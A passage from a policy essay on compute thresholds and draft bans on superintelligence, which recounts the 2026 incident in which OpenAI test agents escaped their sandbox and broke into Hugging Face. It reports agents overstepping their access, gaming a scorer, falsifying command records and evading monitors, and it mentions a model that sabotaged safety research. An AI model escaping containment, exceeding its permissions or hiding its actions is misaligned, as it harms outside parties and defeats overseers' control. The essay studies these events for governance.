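The absolute rates depend on the tasks, as Opus 5.5's two figures show, but Claude's rates were far below Grok's and Gemini's on both tests. Differences in RL compute probably don't explain the whole gap. Differences in what the companies reward, or in how they train against cheating, seem a likelier explanation, but nobody can check without knowing how much RL compute each model used. A low rate may also partly reflect concealment. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that RL can teach models to evade monitors when that is the most efficient way to earn a reward.

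### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack flawed software. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work to see the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could download software packages through a shared internal service.

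Warning signs began in May, when agents in training started leaving notes for one another on that service and some reached the internet through it. In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the service. A security alert led staff to the activity the next day, but the responders on duty advised that there was no need to stop the run. The service crashed on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July, but the agents reached the internet again the next day.

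OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 of which exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 later joined the attack. One agent coordinated much of the earlier work by assigning tasks to other agents, which delegated parts of them. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the group.

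According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers between 11 and 13 July. They gained administrator-level access to parts of the company's systems, took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused an account at a second company and broke into a customer's application at a third.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It called the attack "different from anything we had handled before". Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said the agents' sophistication had made the company suspect a leading AI lab, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agent Went Rogue, Broke Out of Testing Sandbox* reports. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. By then, agents in later runs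 had also taken control of parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets.

The damage was limited. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 logged events and found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. It closed the routes they had used, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced its credentials. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds that Hugging Face's defences blocked 84 operations against stores of credentials and keys, though the agents opened one store containing 136 keys. Hugging Face found no bulk copying of its databases, but Dubach cautions that its findings cover only the logs and machines it examined. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

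### Why the agents did it

OpenAI describes the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find the answers online, but METR thinks the agents did it mainly to learn how the scorer worked. To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent submits a piece of data, the "flag", to prove that its attack worked. According to METR, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce flags without attacking anything. But they assumed that the scorer would also read the record of their actions and disqualify them for cheating, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it, although OpenAI had apparently never built such a check.

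METR's numbers are approximate because its team spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which it calls often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records. The team is more certain that the agents in those records tried to hide what they had done. About 7% of the records it evaluated contained small falsifications, in which an agent ran a different command from the one it appeared to run.

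Broken tasks were an important trigger. No OpenAI model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and METR confirms that some are impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board if OpenAI let them reason for longer.

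The instructions mattered even more. When OpenAI later reran the test with the standing instructions and software it uses in its products, it found that agents' tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI wrote the test after the incident. But the model, and therefore its training compute, was the same in both conditions, so a fixed compute limit would treat them alike. An agreement meant to guard against theft or deliberate misuse would still have to assume that the model might run without careful instructions.

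Eric Brandwine, an Amazon security engineer, told SC Media that the incident was less about models going rogue than about the infrastructure and controls around them (*Hugging Face 'attacker' revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*). He is right that better isolation would have stopped this attack. But the agents attacked Hugging Face even though they recognised that this went beyond their assigned tasks, and a more capable model would need stronger isolation.

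### The amount of compute behind the incident

OpenAI has not linked the incident to a specific amount of compute. It says only that the internal research model behind most of the attack was "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale and played a smaller part. It does not define "scale", which could mean the number of parameters, pretraining compute or total training compute.

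If the two models were similar in size and pretraining, the difference in their behaviour would suggest that post-training mattered, since OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and teamwork. But OpenAI does not say how much RL either model received or how many agents ran on each, and a model that ran far more often would have had more opportunities to do harm.

Pretraining loss offers a rough substitute. Pachocki reports "transformative" abilities in cybersecurity below a log-perplexity of 0.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol's base model was close to 0.819. If the research model's was similar, a model slightly above 0.8 could already break into a well-defended company, so a loss limit of 0.8 would not have prevented the attack.

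None of this shows how much more capable an agent would have to be to escape for good. OpenAI could still end the test runs, cancel the stolen credentials and delete the accounts the agents had created. By 23 July it had shut down work on the research model's family, apart from one little-used version, which it found and stopped on 29 July. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to survive or keep control of the systems they entered. They showed that breaking out of one test environment was possible, which is only one part of *p*, the chance of a successful takeover in the earlier toy calculation.

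The parties to an agreement could decide that even this was too much and set their limit below the incident's level. That would forbid models as large as one OpenAI was already selling, and OpenAI has since released more capable ones. If they set the limit higher, they could not learn from the incident how much higher was safe.

Developers could also agree to stop a training run when the model begins to misbehave. OpenAI now tracks warning signs at successive RL steps and uses them to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. It also plans to set thresholds for intervening, based on how serious the misbehaviour is. Such a limit would track the behaviour people fear much more directly than a count of FLOP does, and nobody would need to know in advance how much RL is dangerous. But it would depend on monitors that read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI believes its present monitors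 would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but in its own tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading such monitoring in some cases.

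## Draft treaties and bills to prohibit superintelligence

Several groups have drafted rules against superintelligence before anyone knows how much RL is dangerous. The shortest, a public statement from October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". In a draft bill on data centres, the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the statement and names the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among its supporters. The signatories also included Steve Bannon, who advised Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser (Miotti, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*).

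People who agree on little else could sign it partly because it leaves out the difficult details. It has no compute limit, no test for recognising superintelligence and no enforcer. Anyone drafting a treaty or law has to supply all three.

In 2023 Akash Wasil and Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, proposed *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Its main provision was a worldwide ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of compute. Later treaty drafts also cap compute, but the bill ControlAI wrote for the UK Parliament in 2026 does not. It defines superintelligence by what a system can do.

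Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* combines the two methods. He would ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and ban running any AI system at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100 chips. Below those caps, how strictly governments treat a system would depend on his test of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and developers of systems high on all three would face the heaviest regulation and the greatest legal liability for harm. The training cap is high, since Anthropic used less than a tenth of that amount for most of the Claude models it released in 2026.

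### A treaty led by the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote a much stricter and more detailed text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as an AI so far beyond humans in cognitive ability that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

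Nobody could apply that definition to a model that doesn't exist yet, so the draft adds a legal presumption. If a developer breaks the training limits without authorisation, the parties assume that it is trying to build superintelligence. In practice, the limits therefore define the offence:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with advance approval, under monitoring |
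| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

To get approval, a developer must hand over its training code, give inspectors supervised access to its data, and estimate the FLOP the training will use. American and Chinese inspectors then visit the site and check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Either side can refuse permission or demand changes. Once training starts, an international technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour. The body could exempt safe uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

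The United States and China lead the coalition because neither could achieve much alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, it would probably take a couple of years for anyone else to catch up. They expect most other states to join, either to get access to AI infrastructure or because of sanctions. Members would not sell AI chips to states that stayed out.

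At first, an executive council would have only two members, the United States and China. It would appoint the head of the technical body for a four-year term and could veto the body's decisions. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear materials, under which it accepts international inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

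### Why the limit is so low

Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities. They would have preferred a capability threshold, but use compute as the available proxy. They recommend a conservative limit because, they argue, setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

They chose 10²⁴ FLOP because developers were using slightly more than that for models near the frontier in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Models of that size had not caused a catastrophe, so a lower limit seemed safe with the methods of the time and left some room for methods to improve.

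That room has probably gone. The draft cites an older estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, while the more recent estimate by Ho and colleagues is sixfold. After 13 months at those rates, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what took about 3 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2025. The limit would now permit models about as capable as the ones it originally excluded. Those models were not a threat to humanity either, so this is not an emergency, but a government that signed the draft today would be accepting a weaker agreement than its drafters intended.

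The drafters also wanted to stop early because their agreement mostly controls training and would let people keep using existing models. If one of those models were already dangerous to run, governments would also have to control its use, which would require much more intrusive monitoring. This argument was stronger in 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A ban on new training would not remove the models used in that attack.

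Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited US and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, as a precedent for numerical caps. But kilotons measure the explosion itself, and both governments had a good idea of what 150 of them would do, whereas FLOP measures what goes into a model, and its relationship to danger is unknown. A better parallel might be the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which they also cite. It limited the size of warships, an imperfect proxy for fighting power, and made the signatories scrap ships they already had.

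### Chips and research

A limit on training is of little use if someone can hide the chips, so the draft applies to any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, share a very fast connection or work together on a task. Countries would have 120 days to move every such group into declared facilities open to inspection, and would have to update their lists at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction.

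Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about a week to perform 10²² operations. Scher and colleagues chose the two figures together so that a hobbyist would be unlikely to reach the reporting level by accident and an illegal run on a small hidden cluster would be extremely slow.

The draft's most controversial part is a ban on some research. Without it, better algorithms could eventually make ordinary computers dangerous, and governments would have to monitor those too. Algorithms can also improve in jumps. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A completely different approach to AI might reduce it much further.

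Parties would therefore forbid research that makes general AI models more capable or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think this ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, and because governments already restrict some nuclear and chemical research. The number of skilled people is becoming a less useful guide to enforceability as AI systems do more of the research.

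### Changing the limits and ending the ban

The figures are guesses, so the procedure for correcting them is important. The technical body proposes changes. If waiting would create a security risk, its director-general can immediately change the FLOP limits, the chip limit or the boundaries of forbidden research. An emergency change needs the council's approval to last more than thirty days.

Suppose inspectors see alarming behaviour in a model trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The director-general could cut the limit to 10²³ the same day, but if either the United States or China objected, the limit would return to 10²⁴ a month later. The veto also protects against a careless increase, since neither country could raise the limit alone. Still, better methods make a fixed limit less effective every year, so a deadlock would favour whichever side wanted weaker rules.

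The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions when alignment researchers have had years of success, experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, and there are strong controls on misuse. A single project under global monitoring might then proceed cautiously. They expect this could take decades. They acknowledge that leaders might have to choose between the risk that a secret project will succeed and the risk of abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence themselves.

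Scher and colleagues believed the plan would work technically if governments adopted it immediately, but said there was no political will to do so. They therefore also described a gradual route that would start with transparency measures. The drawbacks they listed included lost benefits from AI, the loss of America's lead, leaks of sensitive information and some added risk of authoritarian abuse. They thought racing to superintelligence carried a greater risk of authoritarianism, since it could give a handful of people unrivalled power.

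### The UK bill

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons. According to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*, ControlAI had drafted the bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, as a first step towards an international agreement.

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes almost identical wording from the bill after its introduction.

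This definition does not depend on intelligence, so it would include a system with one devastating skill and exclude a highly intelligent one that could not threaten the authorities. It is close to Cohen's view that what matters is whether an agent can escape human control, and it has the same problem, because whether a system qualifies depends on how well the police and army are prepared.

ControlAI's draft therefore also regulates three kinds of "precursor":

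- Compute is a precursor resource. Designated suppliers must keep records of who uses it and how much, but there is no limit on the amount.
- Precursor skills include breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all with little human involvement. Developers must take precautions against materially improving these skills.
- Automated AI research is a precursor accelerant, and pursuing it intentionally is a crime.

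The rules on skills come closest to regulating RL itself. The Home Secretary would have to write regulations that prevent "training, fine-tuning, reinforcement, or other optimisation processes" from rewarding the listed skills. Developers would also have to look for other abilities that might transfer to those skills.

Anyone who intentionally or recklessly helped to develop superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and a court would order its model destroyed unless investigators needed it as evidence. The Home Secretary could also issue an emergency order to stop work on a model for up to six months at a time, even if the developer had broken no law.

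The offences apply only if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work takes place in the UK. A company could therefore avoid the law by moving its researchers abroad, so the draft also obliges the government to seek a worldwide ban and to hold ministerial meetings on the subject twice a year.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, an American bill, uses a compute threshold for a temporary pause and a capability definition for a permanent ban. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version a day later.

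The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would generally cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, whether on integers or decimals. Developers therefore could not avoid the rule by switching to integer arithmetic. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or release one that was not already available. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The department's head would adjust the threshold every year.

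After that, developers would need the department's permission to build advanced models, and again to release them. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide) adds that the department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, altered or disabled.

The definition of superintelligence changed in the weeks before the bill's introduction. On 3 September, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defined superintelligence as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By 23 September, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the definition was an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or one able "to destroy or disempower humanity".

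The earlier wording might have permanently banned some models on sale in September 2026, because they arguably matched people across a broad range of tasks. The later announcement also left out the phrase about easy modification. That phrase could have covered a strong base model that needed only a little RL to become superintelligent, one of the cases that worry people most.

The three texts also give different people the power to enforce the ban and to end it:

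| Text | Use of compute | Main enforcer | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | Hard limits on training | US–China council and its technical body | Both countries agree that conditions are safe |
| ControlAI's UK draft | Monitored, with no limit | Home Secretary and the courts | Parliament repeals it |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Threshold of 10²⁵ for the pause | New federal department and the courts | The pause ends once rules are in place, but only Congress can lift the ban |

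### Heavy reinforcement learning just below a limit

Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, a model that used 90% of the allowed compute, half of it on RL for tasks that take weeks to complete, would use 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP each for pretraining and RL. The total would be within the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but the RL would use 4.5 times the separate limit on post-training.

It is unclear whether that makes the model illegal. The draft forbids "any post-training run" above 10²³ FLOP and defines post-training as a training run that follows pretraining, so read literally, it prohibits the model. But Scher and colleagues say in their notes that they intend this limit for models that existed before the agreement. On that reading, inspectors could approve the model. One more sentence in the treaty would settle the question, and would decide whether new models faced any separate limit on RL.

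A developer might also split the training into several runs, since the definitions leave open whether successive runs on the same model count together. Fifty RL runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP add up to 4.5 × 10²³, yet each is small enough to need no approval. The chip rules make this less attractive because RL typically uses chips at 5–20% of their peak speed, so the fifty runs would take 4.5 to 18 years on an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s.

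Starting from a strong existing model would be much quicker. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released many of them for anyone to download. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, generating a token and learning from it takes about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP. A single run of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP would therefore cover about 11 billion tokens, or 1.1 million rollouts of 10,000 tokens each. The run would take one to four months on the same 16 chips, and nobody would have to report it. If Shen and colleagues' chess results carry over, such a model would also gain more from the same amount of RL than a weaker one.

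For runs above 10²² FLOP, the list of approved techniques is a better defence than the limits. It covers RL algorithms, so the technical body could refuse to approve RL on long tasks, or approve it only in small amounts. The agreement would then be close to the 2024 *Science* proposal to forbid long-term planning agents, which would cover the test model directly if a few weeks counted as a long horizon. But the draft does not specify what belongs on the list.

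In the United States, a model that used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would fall outside the pause and would not count as an advanced system. The result could depend on how regulators counted rollouts. The hypothetical model in the first section used 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the developer learned from every rollout, but about 1.45 × 10²⁵ if it discarded rollouts as often as one small experiment did. If the model turned out to be superhuman in most domains, the permanent ban would apply regardless of compute, and a reckless developer could go to prison. That threat might make developers careful, but the model would already exist by the time anyone found that it was superhuman.

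The UK draft would judge the test model quite differently, by whether the RL rewarded or improved one of the listed skills, regardless of compute. Training an agent to break into computers would be illegal whether it took 10²⁰ FLOP or 10²⁶. This fits the experimental evidence that the danger depends heavily on what training rewards. However, the list covers only skills, and a model can also learn bad intentions. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, RL on programming tasks produced a model that sometimes sabotaged safety research, although the training hadn't rewarded sabotage and the list doesn't include it.

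Aguirre's training cap would allow a test model trained with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. His criteria for autonomy, generality and intelligence would probably put it in the strictest category, since RL on long tasks is a good way to increase autonomy. Its developer would then face regulation and liability, but these may not deter a developer who expects to control the most powerful system in the world.

### Too vague or too broad

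Critics can object that definitions of superintelligence are too vague to enforce or so broad that they forbid useful work. The main American definition can be criticized as vague. Suppose regulators test a model in 100 fields, and it beats the average person in 80 of them but the best expert in only 20. It "exceeds human cognitive performance" across most domains if "human" means an average person, but not if it means an expert. The result also depends on who chooses the fields. This vagueness matters in a law that carries a 20-year prison sentence, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't make clear what it forbids.

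The part about destroying or disempowering humanity is clearer but almost impossible to prove in time. A prosecutor would have to rely on tests of lesser abilities, and a model might detect that it is being tested.

ControlAI's draft avoids some of this by letting courts presume a substantial risk of superintelligence when someone's work has materially improved a precursor skill. This would leave prosecutors with much less to prove, but it would also make the law much broader. The draft's definition of acquiring money sets no minimum amount, so an agent that ran an online shop and earned enough to rent its own server might meet it. Deliberately improving the agent's ability to run the shop could then count as helping to develop superintelligence, and the developer could not cite the benefits as a defense.

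Computer security raises a similar problem. Companies use AI agents to find flaws in their own systems, and an agent that is good at this can usually break into other people's systems too. Miotti says a ban would not affect AI for defence, science and economic competitiveness. Under the draft's wording, that would depend on how experts and courts interpreted a "material" improvement.

The rule on automated research could be too weak. It applies only if the AI influences the aims or methods of the research and no human has specified or approved them before each important stage. A company could have an employee approve each stage of the AI's plan as a formality, which would probably satisfy the wording of the rule but defeat its purpose.

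For an earlier amendment, described in its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, ControlAI defined superintelligence differently, as AI that could "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system had to be able to do all three, whereas the bill requires only serious damage to national security through an ability to get around the authorities.

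Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad, since it might cover a spellchecker. Their definition of superintelligence is no easier to test than the others. They avoid relying on it by tying the offence to a number of operations, which gives developers a much clearer idea of what is illegal. But this limit bans many harmless models and, as the unreported RL run illustrates, might allow a dangerous one.

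These objections justify improving the drafts, but they don't show that a ban is unworkable. Many laws combine a vague principle with precise rules that officials can update. The American bill and the UK draft both leave much of the detail to later regulations. But regulators implementing a ban on superintelligence would lack the same evidence about RL that the legislators lacked.

### Prospects in December 2026

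Neither country has enacted a ban. Parliament scheduled the UK bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was unlikely to go much further, because bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support. More than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, but the government called a ban the wrong approach, Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government has not ruled out narrower measures against threats to national security, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

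In the United States, both versions of the Sanders–Casar bill were still in committee in November. Some employees of leading AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, but the *Los Angeles Times* article "Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence" (2026) said it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

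That control is about to end. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and that Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original supporters, wants them to take up a pause and a ban on their first day. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill, since unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January. If it passes, Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. He told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", although he was using the word to mean AI in general.

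## Compute limits in law and the cost of setting them wrongly

Compute thresholds are already law in the European Union, California and New York, while bills to ban superintelligence are still pending. None of these laws bans training runs, whatever their size. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must assess the risks and disclose certain information, but can normally proceed.

### Duties above 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP

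The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest rules for model developers for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. It presumes that a general-purpose model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will exceed the threshold. It may know this before training begins, because the Commission expects developers to estimate the compute in advance. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

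The developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced, using forecasts from scaling studies as evidence. It must follow the rules while the Commission decides, and it cannot argue that its safety measures have made a highly capable model harmless. The Commission can also apply the same rules to a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP because of its capabilities.

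Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone rules for high-risk uses of AI. The key changes listed in Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* don't include the compute threshold, and the duties on general-purpose models stayed in force.

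California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework and update it every year, report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, and protect whistleblowers (ZwillGen, 2025). The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*).

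New York changed its threshold before it took effect. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026) describes the RAISE Act as the governor signed it in December 2025. That version defined a frontier model as one that either exceeded 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million in compute, or imitated such a model at a compute cost of over $5 million. An amendment in March 2026 replaced these thresholds with California's. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* lists no rule on imitation in the final version.

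| Law | Threshold | Who has the fullest duties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Anyone who puts such a model on the EU market | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | The same | January 2027 |

New York will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. New York opened a registration portal in November, and fines will reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A similar Illinois law starts in 2027.

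The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that compulsory transparency is the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is reasonable if regulators will have time to respond to what they learn, but transparency would not help much against a training run whose first result was an agent nobody could control. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a proposed successor to the RAISE Act could limit the computing resources AI companies use, which would be closer to a real cap.

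### Which operations count

All three laws use total compute, so their effect on RL depends on what counts toward the total. The EU guidelines are fairly detailed about this. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification, but the definition doesn't specify the components.

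| Compute used for | EU guidelines | California |
|---|---|---|
| RL updates to the model | Counted | Counted |
| Generating rollouts, including discarded ones | Probably counted | Unclear |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Counted | Unclear |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | Not counted | Unclear |
| Training a larger model for this one to imitate | Not counted | Unclear |
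| Training a separate model to score rollouts | Not counted | Unclear |
| Failed experiments whose results are thrown away | Not counted | Unclear |
| Later training by the same developer | Counted | Counted |

The entry for rollouts is only "probably" because the Commission doesn't name them, and counting them rests on their similarity to private synthetic data.

This ambiguity alone can determine whether a model is above the threshold. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens. In RL, the model learns from 5 trillion tokens of rollouts but processes 24 times as many, the ratio in the small experiment from the first section.

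| What the developer counts | Total FLOP | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Also learning from rollouts | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Also generating the rollouts it learned from | 6.8 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Also generating the discarded rollouts | 1.14 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

The last total exceeds 10²⁶ if the ratio is above about 17. A developer with a more efficient RL method would stay below the threshold no matter how it counted its compute.

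The measuring method can also determine which side of the EU threshold a pretraining run falls on. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recompute them when needed. Repeating the whole forward calculation adds about 2 FLOP per parameter per token to the usual 6. The Commission lets developers leave this out, but an estimate based on chip utilization would include it unless someone subtracted it. The same run could therefore be estimated at 9 × 10²⁴ or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

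Distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, leaves a much bigger gap. For example, a model with a trillion active parameters might take 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, then use 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to write a trillion tokens of private worked examples. A second model, with 100 billion active parameters, uses 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining and 6 × 10²³ to learn from the examples. Under the EU guidelines, the second model's total is 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold. Including the larger model's training would make the total about 36 times as high.

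New York's 2025 wording would have covered this second model. At $2 per H100-hour, with the chips running at half their peak speed, training it would cost nearly $10 million, well above the $5 million minimum. A good argument against counting the larger model's training in full is that one large model can teach hundreds of small ones, most of them harmless. But an agreement on dangerous agents would still need some rule for models taught by larger ones, because a smaller model can learn by imitation what the larger one learned through RL.

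Another problem arises when a different company modifies a model. The Commission generally treats that company as responsible for the modified model only if it used more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and another uses 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train it further with RL. If the model has 100 billion active parameters and learns from every rollout, that is enough for about 310 million rollouts of 10,000 tokens. The finished model has used 1.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, yet apparently neither company would have to notify the Commission, whereas the first company would have had to if it had done all the training itself. The Commission calls the one-third rule indicative and expected few modifications to reach it in 2025, so it may change the rule as RL grows.

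### Which 2026 models California covers

IT之家 reported a disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but it is unclear whether that figure includes RL. If it does, most of the models are not frontier models under California or New York law, but if it leaves RL out, some of them may be.

New York defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a frontier model, so training a single model above the compute threshold is enough to qualify. Chip Dispatch names both Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that must register. But New York's definition of catastrophic risk refers to frontier models, so it apparently wouldn't cover a Claude model below the threshold that escaped Anthropic's control.

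OpenAI's published loss figures don't show which of its models are covered, because nobody can convert a loss into FLOP without knowing the training methods. A complete list of covered models would require a breakdown of pretraining, RL and synthetic data from every developer.

The EU threshold is a tenth of California's, so Anthropic would have duties in Europe but not in California for a Claude model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. However, the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. The main model in the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research model, so it might have been outside the definition at the time. New York's law handles this better because it covers the risks of developing, storing and using a frontier model as well as releasing it.

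### Compute as a first filter

Researchers were already arguing about these weaknesses in 2024. Heim and Koessler, who argued for using compute as a first filter, also pointed out that a threshold spares small developers, who can't afford enough compute to reach it.

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab Cohere For AI, took the opposite side that year in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing fast. Small models kept overtaking larger ones, and techniques applied after pretraining could greatly improve a model for little extra compute. If governments used compute at all, she wanted them to combine it with other measures of risk and to let the thresholds move with the field, for example by covering a fixed percentage of the year's largest models.

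Events since then have mostly supported Hooker's description of the technology. OpenAI's o3 beat GPT-4.5 on Anthropic's index despite a slightly worse pretraining loss, and Anthropic advanced the frontier with models below California's threshold. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thinks a large part of the speedup in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently, which a FLOP count would not capture.

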